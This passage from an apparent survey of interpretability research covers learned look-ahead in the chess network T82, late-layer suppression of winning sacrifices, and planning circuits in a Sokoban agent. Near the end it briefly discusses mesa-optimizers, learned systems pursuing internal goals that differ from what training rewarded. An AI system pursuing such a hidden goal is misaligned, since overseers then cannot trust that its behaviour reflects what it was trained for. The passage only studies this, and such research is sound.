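In the early layers, patching h6 necessarily has the largest effect, because the two inputs differ only on that square. In the middle layers, patching h4 has the largest effect. In the late layers, it is g6, where the policy head gets its score for Ng6+. The information that the sacrifice works seems to move through T82 from the blocked square, h6, to the mating square, h4, and then to g6, the destination of the correct move.

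The same sequence appears in the averages over 22,500 puzzles. Patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowers the log odds of the right move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues set aside the two target squares and the altered square, then chose the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle. Patching that square lowers the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which reduces 50 percent to about 37 percent.

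The second move's target square has no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why, but one sensible explanation they suggest is that hiding the opponent's best reply shouldn't make the first move look worse.

### The connection from h4 to g6

T82 has 360 attention heads, each with a 64-by-64 table of weights. When Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time, L12H12 had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 weights carries information from the target square of the third move to that of the first. In the Ng6+ puzzle, this connection runs from h4 to g6.

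They then set that single weight to zero. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5, enough to reduce its probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Such a large effect from one weight is surprising, since the network has about 1.5 million attention weights. But the drop was smaller in most puzzles, so T82 must usually either have other ways to get the information or not need it.

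Jenner and colleagues also found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. These heads might compute what a piece would do after its future move. To test this, they blocked information from leaving the third move's target square, only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. If a rook lands on h4, for example, they block the rook heads from carrying information from h4 to any square except the one the rook came from. They ran this test only on puzzles that continue beyond the third move, so that there were still later moves to compute.

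In 60 percent of those puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking h4 in the heads for other pieces had little effect, and so did blocking a random square. The first comparison is more useful because it shows that the drop depends on which heads h4 is blocked in.

### Reading the third move from the activations

Patching shows that h4 matters, but not that the network has picked out Rh4 as the move to come. To look for the move itself, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12. Its first step predicts the third move's target square, *t*₃, from the first's, *t*₁:

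Pr(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = softmax<sub>y</sub>(**h**<sub>y</sub>ᵀ**U**ᵀ**Vh**<sub>t₁</sub> + *c*)

Here **h**<sub>y</sub> holds the 768 activations on square *y*, and *c* is a learned constant. The learned matrices **U** and **V** each reduce 768 activations to 32 numbers. The dot product of the two sets of 32 numbers gives each square a score for the softmax. In the Ng6+ puzzle, this step compares g6 with every square and should pick h4. The second step, which has its own matrices, compares h4 with every square and should pick d4, where the rook starts.

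They trained the probe on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Applied after layer 12, it found the right target square 92 percent of the time. The same probe trained on a copy of T82 with random weights was right 15 percent of the time, and guessing among the 64 squares would be right less than 2 percent of the time.

The comparison with the random network shows that the probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself, but ordinary chess features could still be enough for it to succeed, such as "this rook can reach h4" and "a rook on h4 would attack the king". A probe on the weak network would be a stricter comparison, since that network has learned some chess but can't solve these puzzles. If that probe did nearly as well, the 92 percent result would be weak evidence of look-ahead.

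In *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that the probe result alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. The patching and attention results do show that the network uses something on h4, but concluding that it represents future moves takes further argument.

### What the filter leaves out

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept 2.5 percent. They dropped a puzzle if the weak network gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10 percent, because pattern matching might then be enough to solve it. They also dropped it if T82 gave any of those moves less than 50 percent. Finally, they dropped it if the weak network gave the opponent's expected reply less than 50 percent, because without a predictable reply there would be no single third move to look for.

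They set these thresholds by looking at puzzles, not at results. But in his post about the study, Jenner says early results on unfiltered puzzles were noisy, and removing the puzzles the weak network could solve made the results "instantly cleaner". This is a reasonable way to find a mechanism, but it means the averages describe positions selected to show that mechanism.

The filter favours sacrifices. In 83 percent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. The effects are generally much weaker in the 17 percent of remaining puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere. The most striking effect reverses in these puzzles, where the single weight in L12H12 matters less than the head's other 4,095 weights together.

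The study shows that T82 uses something like look-ahead in some sharp positions, but it doesn't show how often. Jenner's impression is that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and he points out that much of the network's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. Some puzzles show no effect even after filtering. Jenner told Filan his best guess is that the network always does some look-ahead, but that it often makes no difference because simpler rules already give the answer.

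The published version extends the results to the value head. It also explains that the team kept only puzzles T82 solved because nobody knows which line to look for when it gets one wrong. Sandmann and colleagues later got similar results on puzzles where the network's final answer is wrong.

### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Cruz also sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land, and this turned out to matter a great deal:

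| Where the first three moves land | Effect of patching the third move's target | Heads with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| First and second on one square, third elsewhere (as in Ng6+, hxg6, Rh4) | Strong | L12H12 |
| Three different squares | Moderate | None |
| Second and third on one square | Weak | None |
| All on one square | Can't be separated from the first move's | L11H10 and L11H13 |

A similar ranking holds for the fifth move. Its target square matters most when the third and fourth moves land on the same square and the fifth lands on a different one. In some of these puzzles, L12H12 also carries information from the fifth move's square to the first's. Cruz concludes that the network has learned a mechanism tied to the pattern of moves, whether it occurs at moves 1 to 3 or 3 to 5. Cruz based this rule on the same puzzles that support it and lists some that break it, so it needs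 testing on new puzzles.

The seventh move is about the furthest ahead that T82 represents. Patching that move's square has a small effect, and a probe for the move does only slightly better than one trained on a random network, so "seven moves ahead" somewhat overstates what T82 does.

The probes also predicted the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no clear direct effect, perhaps because the network uses the information indirectly.

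Head L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and head L12H17 matters more when it doesn't. A general procedure for playing out moves probably wouldn't switch heads depending on how the line ends.

### Two lines at once

Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from search, which compares several lines of play. A network could follow one promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on some safe move without examining where that move leads. This would be look-ahead but arguably not search.

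To test whether T82 represents more than one line, Cruz needed positions where it splits its probability between two first moves, with predictable continuations on different squares. Only about 600 of Lichess's four million puzzles qualified. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

This is good evidence that T82 follows two lines in the same pass, because the third move's square affects a choice two moves earlier. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them. Suppose both first moves have a score of 2, so each gets a probability of 50 percent. If patching lowers one score to 1, the other move rises to 73 percent because the probabilities have to add up to 1. The two lines need not interact before the scores are converted to probabilities, and Cruz found that L12H12 mostly handles them separately. The plotted groups are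 also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each.

Jenner described a related trial to Filan. In a few hand-made positions with two ways to start a checkmate, blocking one left T82's estimate of its winning chances high, while blocking both made it drop. A player who had seen both mates would react the same way. But the team never found a way to test this on many puzzles and didn't publish the trial.

### Calculation or a very good memory for patterns?

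A commenter on Jenner's post argued that T82 may not look ahead at all. It could learn that Ng6+ tends to work when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn exceptions, for example that the sacrifice fails if a black knight on g2 guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check. A network that had memorised all this would still need information about h4, so patching h4 would do the same damage and a probe could find the square just as easily.

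Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between the two. A rule might apply only to a king on h8, or also to its mirror image on a8, or to any capture on g6 when the h-pawn can't safely recapture. If the rule is broad enough, it becomes a general method. He placed T82 in the middle. The commenter agreed that the boundary may be blurry, but maintained that some rules in this range are plainly pattern recognition and would still produce every result in the study.

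That objection is strong against the first patching result and the probe, but weaker against L12H12. If T82 had stored thousands of separate tactical patterns, there would be no particular reason for so many of them to depend on one connection, from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. Cruz's finding that the same head also serves later moves also counts against the objection. But the head works best for one kind of line, a sacrifice followed by a capture and a blow elsewhere, and a broad pattern would cover lines of that kind.

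T82 probably has some shared machinery for following certain kinds of short, forcing lines, alongside a great many patterns. The evidence that it searches in the full sense is much weaker. Cruz also concedes that these methods can't settle whether the behaviour is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Researchers have found planning in networks that play the box-pushing game Sokoban, so a network could plausibly learn to plan, but this isn't evidence about T82.

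### Experiments that would separate the readings

The commenter proposed leaving one type of checkmate out of the value head's training but keeping it in the policy head's, so that the network would still learn to play the moves. A network that looks ahead through its own moves to the checkmate should also predict the win, while one that relies on patterns should not, because it never learned to associate this pattern with winning. Jenner expected the value head to predict the win either way if the type of mate was narrow, because the two heads share most of the network. The omitted type would therefore have to be broad, such as all back-rank mates.

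An easier test could use T82 as it is. Researchers could take positions where Ng6+ works and add a black piece that can stop the mate. In some positions the defence would be common in the training games, and in others it would almost never occur there. The training data are public, so researchers can count how often each defence occurs. A network that plays out the line should reject the sacrifice about equally often in both cases, provided the rare defences are no harder to detect. If it rejects the sacrifice only when the defence is common, it is relying on stored exceptions.

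The most direct test would be to change the future move that the network represents and see whether its first move changes accordingly. Suppose White can prepare a mate with either the knight or the rook, and T82 chooses the knight. Replacing the knight's mating move with the rook's in T82's representation should make it switch to the rook's preparatory move. Jenner told Filan that his team had no such result. Subtracting the probe's direction often made T82 play badly, but so did random changes of similar size.

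Researchers extracting concepts could fit a concept vector on T82 and measure its score on new positions before and after cutting the connection in L12H12. If the score falls sharply, the vector depends on a calculated move, and a player would have to calculate too. If the score barely changes, a player may be able to recognise the concept at sight, although the network may also have another way to do the same calculation.

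## When the network finds the right move and plays another

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* draws its evidence from puzzles that T82 solves, so the look-ahead mechanism and the right move always appeared together. This leaves open whether the mechanism decides what T82 plays. Checking this requires positions where the mechanism works but T82 still plays the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) began looking inside T82 for such cases in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, and have since expanded the study into *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They found thousands of puzzles in which an earlier layer favours the winning move and the final layer rejects it.

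### Reading a move from every layer

They use the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced for language models in a 2020 blog post. It shows what a network would output if it stopped early. Logits are the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. In T82, the lens feeds the activations from an earlier layer into the policy head, which normally receives only the last layer's. Doing this at each layer gives a probability for every legal move at that depth.

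T82 needs a modified lens because of where it normalises its activations. Normalising gives a list of numbers a standard average and spread, then multiplies them by learned scales and adds learned constants. Many language models normalise only the copy of the activations that a layer reads, so the lens can simply skip the remaining layers. T82 normalises the activations themselves, twice per layer:

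**h**′ = LN(α**h** + attention(**h**))

**h**<sub>next</sub> = LN(α**h**′ + MLP(**h**′))

Here LN is the normalisation and α is a fixed number. Skipping the later layers would also skip rescaling that the policy head relies on. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the later attention and MLP outputs to zero but keep the normalisation and its learned scales. They drop the learned constants, which is debatable, but keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

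They then had the layers play each other, 400 games per pairing, with each layer always choosing its top move. T82's layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| Policy read from | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Full network | 2,268 |

Strength rises by 642 points up to layer 5, by only 89 over the next five layers, and by 1,186 over the last four, so Sandmann and colleagues divide the network into three phases. The move ranking also changes late. In 10,000 positions from engine games, the typical correlation between a layer's ranking and the final one is negative at first, stays low until about layer 12, and then rises sharply. Other chess networks may form their rankings earlier. In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar (2024) found that the early layers of a chess language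 model already identify moves that the final layer ranks highly.

T82 may have computed a lot by layer 10 despite its rating of 1,082 there. The policy head can only use information in the form it was trained on, and the look-ahead head L12H12 comes later, in layer 12.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) tested whether stronger play uses deeper layers in Maia-3, which imitates human players and isn't superhuman. Maia-3 takes a rating as an input, so the same weights can imitate players of different strengths. The study removed each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn and calculated the average layer of the heads, weighted by how much each removal changed a move's score. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper into the network's eight layers.

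An early head kept contributing about as much as before, while some later heads contributed several times more. Even blunders shifted deeper, although they became less likely, so the shift doesn't just reflect confidence in good moves. Sacrifices shifted no further than the best alternative in the same position. The Maia-3 results therefore give no reason to think that sacrifices in particular depend on late layers, but T82 processes them very differently near its output.

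### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one where the right first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of them from Lichess. They filtered the puzzles much as the original look-ahead study did, except that T82 had to get the first move wrong. It still had to give more than 50 percent probability to each of the player's later moves, so it can continue the winning line once the first move is played.

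In one example, Black has a forced win with Qxf1+, and every other move loses. T82 gives Qxf1+ a probability of 88.3 percent at layer 12, 30.6 percent at layer 13 and 5.8 percent at the output. It retreats the queen to c8 instead. This is a clearer failure than BT4's uncertainty over Qxh7+, where the other moves may also have been winning. Across the forgotten puzzles, T82 gives other winning moves an average probability of only 0.7 percent.

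In 87.3 percent of these puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material balance falls below its starting level at some point in the line. T82 plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 percent. Yet when Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the positions after the moves, its value head rated the position after the right move as better in 97.0 percent of the puzzles.

The look-ahead mechanism also works much the same way in forgotten puzzles as in solved ones. Patching the third move's target square has an unusually large effect, and cutting the single connection in L12H12 lowers the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the forgotten puzzles. A probe finds the third move up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. Part of that gap is probably because the forgotten puzzles are harder, since a probe on an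 untrained network also does worse on them.

The loss happens very late. The right move ranks first in 43.7 percent of forgotten puzzles at layer 13, and in 63.4 percent after the attention step in layer 14. Only T82's last MLP remains before the policy head, and after it the figure is zero, because forgotten puzzles are by definition ones that T82 fails. The last layer still makes T82 stronger overall. By the Elo formula, the full network would score about 97 points in a hundred games against layer 13.

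### A preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues blame "safety priors", general preferences for safe moves that T82 learned because they are usually right. To look for them, they measured how each layer's move probabilities would change a Stockfish concept *c*, such as king safety:

Δ*c*<sub>ℓ</sub> = Σ<sub>m</sub> π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(now)]

Suppose layer ℓ gives a weight of 0.7 to a capture that lowers king safety by 20 points and 0.3 to a retreat that raises it by 10. The weighted average is −11, so this layer's moves make the king less safe on average. In T82, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers give more weight to moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

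This shift in the moves could have many causes, so they used steering as a causal test. They calculated which direction in a layer's activations most increases the final policy's preference for a concept, averaged it over 10,000 ordinary positions, and added or subtracted a multiple of it on all 64 squares. The best result came from steering T82 at layer 13 to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its moves. They chose the steering strength on half of a general set of 10,000 puzzles and tested it on the other half, where it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent.

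Steering at one fixed strength recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles not used to choose that strength. The network had failed all of these puzzles, so steering could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The general set is a fairer test because it also includes puzzles the network already solved. On that set, T82 solved 519 more puzzles with steering but missed 129 that it had solved without it. The figures for the general set imply that it contains about 450 forgotten puzzles, or about one in 22.

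Fifty random directions helped much less, so the gain doesn't come from just any disturbance of the activations. But almost every forgotten puzzle begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and a "safety" direction might simply make T82 play more of those. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each Stockfish concept separates such moves from others. Concepts that separated them better also tended to steer better, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.45 on two measures of success. Three of the four safety concepts steered clearly better than this relationship predicts, and the fourth, own king safety, only slightly better.

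Steering also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that T82 hadn't solved at any layer. In those puzzles, the lens found no earlier correct answer for steering to restore. Steering probably worked there by making T82 play more boldly, which helps in puzzles. So we can't conclude that T82 had found and then suppressed the answer to all of the recovered 71.7 percent.

Steering at layer 2 provides better evidence of suppression. It recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set, but the right move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. So steering worked mostly by weakening the final layer's suppression of the move, even though it was applied 12 layers earlier. Steering may also make T82 play bad sacrifices in ordinary positions, where there may be no winning sacrifice. Games between the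 steered and unsteered networks would measure any loss of playing strength.

### Did the earlier layer really solve the puzzle?

The lens may be misleading here because it applies the policy head to an unfinished computation. T82 was never trained to choose a move at layer 5, so the activations there may serve some other purpose, and the policy head's output may not show which move the network favors at that point. Even if it does, an early layer may favor the right move for a bad reason.

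The Qxf1+ puzzle shows how this could happen. After layer 0, when T82 has hardly started its computation, the lens gives Qxf1+ 45.7 percent and nearly all of the rest to three other queen captures, which all lose. T82 apparently favours queen captures at that point, and one of them happens to win. In 98.3 percent of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a forcing move, so layers that favour forcing moves will often be right by luck. With 14 layers before the last, the right move also has many chances to rank first at least once.

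At layer 12, however, Qxf1+ rises from 60.3 to 88.3 percent, while its main rival, the losing capture Qxh2+, falls from 23.3 to 3.3 percent. A general preference for captures wouldn't explain this, because both moves are captures. To test whether look-ahead is responsible in other puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the one connection in L12H12 displaced the right move from first place in 29.9 percent of them, while cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together did so in only 9.8 percent.

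Head L13H3, which Cruz had also linked to look-ahead, partly backs up L12H12. Cutting the relevant connection in both heads knocked the right move out of first place in 44.4 percent of the puzzles, compared with 7.5 percent for a control cut. Since T82 may have other routes for the same information, these figures are lower bounds. They are good evidence that luck doesn't explain all of the forgotten puzzles. But the 2,068 puzzles are only about a quarter of the full set, and many of the others may be lucky guesses at an early layer.

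The value head's 97.0 percent preference for the right move should also be read with caution, because it comes from running T82 again after each move, which is a small search. In the puzzle position, the value head gives the player an average winning chance of only 21.6 percent, compared with 63.0 percent in solved puzzles. After the right move, the estimate rises to 75.6 percent. Sandmann and colleagues show that the low estimate fits the moves T82 would play. Averaging the values after each move, weighted by the policy head's probabilities, gives 23.0 percent, and more than half of that comes from the right move. Since neither head's output identifies the win in the puzzle position, it is too strong to say that T82 knows the answer but doesn't play it.

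A better test would use sacrifices that fail. Sandmann and colleagues already have 7,460 positions, made for activation patching, in which a small change spoils the solution. If the lens at layers 12 and 13 still ranks the sacrifice first in most of them, those layers favor sacrifices whether or not they work. If it usually ranks the move lower, those layers distinguish the original position, where the sacrifice wins, from the altered one, where it doesn't. Another option is to train a simple policy head for each layer on the search's moves. Existing methods train such heads to copy the network's final output, which would hide the disagreements that researchers want to study.

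### What search does with these positions

T82's failures on these puzzles don't come from the search it learned to imitate. Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on every forgotten puzzle, and its most visited move was the right one in 99.4 percent of them, with an average of 93.1 percent of the visits. Positions like these were probably too rare in training to correct a preference that usually works.

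The full engine plays the right first move in more of the forgotten puzzles as its search grows. The table gives the share it gets right with the policy from the final layer and with the policy from layer 13.

| Search budget, in positions | Final layer | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Search corrects the mistake because it tries the sacrifice, and the value head then rates the resulting position as good. The final layer only delays this correction. In puzzles that T82 solves, the final layer saves time instead, since layer 13 gets only 76.7 percent of them right without search.

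### Consequences for extracting concepts

T82 contains part of the knowledge needed to find these sacrifices, and both steering and a short search can bring it out. Someone who studied only the moves T82 plays without search would miss this. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in every other Lc0 network they tested, although they ran the causal experiments only on T82. These puzzles come from human games and use familiar tactics, so they aren't examples of machine-only concepts, but a network could override an unfamiliar idea in the same way.

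The method of Schut and colleagues would miss some of these ideas because it starts from positions where two versions of AlphaZero have different top moves. It skips any position where both versions override the same plan and choose the same safe move. Researchers could add positions where an intermediate layer and the final layer have different top moves and the search prefers the intermediate layer's move. Forgotten positions are also a reason to train the student network on the search's move probabilities instead of those from the teacher's policy head.

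The opposite mistake is to assume that a concept found in a middle layer guides play. A probe at layer 12 could detect a sound sacrifice very accurately in positions where T82 retreats its queen instead. Before teaching such a concept as part of how the machine plays, researchers should remove it from the activations and check whether the move changes, both at the policy head and after a full search. If only the policy head's move changes, the concept helps the network pick a good move before searching, but the engine can find the same move by search without it.

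## Recovering a planning algorithm from an agent's weights

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* identified a connection in T82 that carries information about a future move, but did not explain how T82 computes that move. Researchers have a fuller explanation for a much smaller agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Planning ahead helps because boxes can't be pulled, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and an 8-by-8 playing area.

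### An agent that behaves as if it plans

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the agent, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It is model-free, which means that its designers gave it no search procedure like AlphaZero's and no way to simulate its moves. It learned only from rewards.

The version that later researchers studied has three layers. Each layer has a memory of 32 board-sized channels. The layer updates these channels with kernels, small tables of weights that compute a square's new value from that square and its neighbours. Before each move, the agent runs through the three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. The memory carries over to the next move, so the agent can continue working on a plan while it walks.

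Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to handle new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to compute. After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99 percent of unseen levels from the easiest set, compared with 84 percent for an agent designed to simulate future moves. Making DRC wait for up to ten steps before its first move raised its success on harder levels by about 5 percent.

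In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the agent also takes extra time without being made to. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. When they made it wait six steps first, about 75 percent of the early circles disappeared.

We would expect a planner to behave this way, but a large collection of learned rules might too. Researchers had to look inside the network to find out which was responsible.

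### A plan spread over the squares

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard. A planning agent has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and choose its moves because of them. They guessed that DRC might plan with two concepts for each square:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if ever?
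- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if ever?

The answer to each question is one of the four directions or "never". The right answer depends on what the agent does later in the game, so Bush and colleagues could label the squares only after the game had ended.

Linear probes that predicted each answer from the 32 activations at that square in one layer did far better than probes on the raw board. Adding the activations from the eight surrounding squares barely helped, so the agent seems to store its plan for each square in the activations at that square.

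When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps. Over successive ticks, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several often grew at once. In some levels, the agent first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

These pictures are selected examples, but Bush and colleagues also tested the agent on 1,000 games, making it wait for five steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of each. The longer it had waited, the better the probes predicted what it later did. This is consistent with the agent using the extra computation to improve its plan.

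### Making the agent follow another plan

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the agent walks the route, and in others it pushes a box along it. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short route and a direction vector to the activations at the start of the long route. The edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route, which it normally avoids.

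| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits marked only the first step of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. This makes the result much stronger than if the vectors had specified every move. The random vectors did surprisingly well, but their success varied widely. For the agent's route in layer 1, the standard deviation across five random vectors was 32.7 percentage points, almost as large as the average. Some may have accidentally made the short route look blocked.

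The 200 levels of each kind came from only 25 designs, which Bush and colleagues rotated and reflected. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in their 2024 study, using standard levels that need long plans. Editing the direction of a box push changed the agent's move as intended 49.3 percent of the time. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when they counted an edit as successful if it worked for any of the three other directions. The agent often resisted pushes that would have ruined the level, as we would expect if it evaluates its plans.

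### Which channels hold the plan?

Probes show what the plan contains but not how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to explain how it does so from the weights. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and sorted them into groups.

| Group | Channels | What they store |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one particular direction |
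| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will walk in one particular direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Mixtures of several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly the locations of targets |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

They call the first three groups path channels. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. They could read the plan straight from these channels and then study the kernels that connect them. This was much simpler than the work on BT4, where researchers had to train dictionaries to find units with a clear meaning.

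Short-term path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term ones cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. The agent needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is finished, and then moves to a short-term channel.

### One small board, step by step

In this simplified example with made-up numbers, squares are named as in chess. A box on b5 has to reach a target on e2, with no walls nearby. It has to go three squares right and three down.

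Kernels that read the board start the plan at both ends. They activate "push down" and "push right" on the box's square, b5. They also activate the two possible last pushes, "push right" on d2 and "push down" on e3. Extension kernels then lengthen each piece of the plan one square at a time.

| Step | Added from the box | Added from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Down on b5; right on b5 | Right on d2; down on e3 |
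| 1 | Down on b4; right on c5 | Right on c2; down on e4 |
| 2 | Down on b3; right on d5 | Right on b2; down on e5 |

After two steps, the pieces meet and form two complete routes. One goes down to b2 and then right, and the other goes right to e5 and then down. Separate kernels join the pieces at the turns. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so the agent tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

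The box can't leave b5 in both directions, so the network must select one. In the short-term channels, each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others on the same square. Suppose "push down" starts at 1.0 and "push right" at 0.9, and that at each step a channel's new value is 1.5 times its own value minus half of the other's. The values become 1.05 and 0.85, then 1.15 and 0.75, then 1.35 and 0.55, then 1.75 and 0.15. The gap doubles at each step, so a small initial advantage soon determines the direction. Taufeeque and colleagues call this winner-takes-all. In a similar level with two equally good routes, the real network settled the box's direction by about the sixth tick.

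If a wall on c2 blocks the route that goes down first, the network gives "push right" a negative value at the wall. The kernels that extend routes backwards also copy negative values, so this one spreads to b2, b3, b4 and finally b5. "Push down" then ends up with a lower value than "push right" on b5, even though it started with a higher one, and the agent pushes the box right instead. The network can therefore abandon a bad route without a separate mechanism for backtracking.

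### How Taufeeque and colleagues tested the account

Taufeeque and colleagues first tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next. They erased the stored values in some channels and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. This difference isn't just due to the number of channels, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3 percent.

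Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked 86.3 percent of the time with the box-movement channels, compared with 82.5 percent for the earlier probe. With the agent-movement channels, it worked 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for the probe. They think the probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

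Other tests targeted individual mechanisms. In a level with two good routes, cutting the kernels between "push down" and "push right" left both routes active. The test of backtracking used cases where a route lost strength next to a negative value. Making that value positive preserved the route's strength in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 percent for short-term ones. The lower figure is not too surprising, because the short-term channels also use negative values to choose between routes.

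The most convincing test used the account to predict something odd. According to the account, the agent usually takes a short route because it connects first, not because the agent compares lengths, even though each step reduces the agent's reward. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore put two partly drawn routes into the agent's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The agent chose the longer one. When the long route had three squares left and the short one had two, it chose the short one. This is only one level, but the result would be hard to explain without knowing how the agent builds its plans.

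The account also helped to fix the agent's failure on boards much larger than the small ones it trained on, where its routes faded before they reached the target. The agent could solve simple zigzag levels only up to 15 squares wide, but multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 raised that limit to 25. The main text reports success on a 40-by-40 level with a factor of 1.4, but an appendix reports that 1.2 solved it and that 1.4 left the agent stuck in a loop.

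Four more networks, trained from different random starts, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, so the account is not specific to one training run.

### Is this search?

In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search by comparing several plans, because they had looked for a separate value attached to each plan and found none. Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance to a search from both ends. The later study supports something close to Bush's view, because several routes can be active at once and the network keeps the strongest. It may also explain why the 2024 study found no separate values. The strength of a route's activations serves as its value, so there may be no other number to find.

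Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Hubinger wanted researchers to rule out this kind of hidden optimisation before using a model as a microscope. Whether the name fits depends on how much reasoning the definition requires. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that the agent's goal isn't quite what its training rewarded, since the path channels don't record the penalty for a longer route. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but the experiment with two routes shows that researchers can find such a difference by studying the mechanism.

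### What would a complete account require?

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". One demanding standard would be to write the description as an ordinary program, without copying the network's weights, and check that the program makes the same moves as the network on new levels, including the same mistakes.

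The Sokoban account doesn't meet that standard, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe it as partial. They can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also make it choose a different plan for no apparent reason. A program based on their account would have to guess in these cases.

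Their descriptions of the channels are also approximate. They predicted each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves. For the box-movement channels, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was about 0.66. They treat this as a lower bound because their labels only record whether a move happens, while the channels also contain routes that were rejected or are still being built.

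Still, the account covers much more than the pathway for Qxh7+ in BT4, which applies to a single chess position. The extension kernels apply to every square of every level, so someone who understands them can predict what happens on a board that nobody has tried.

### Would it work for chess or Go?

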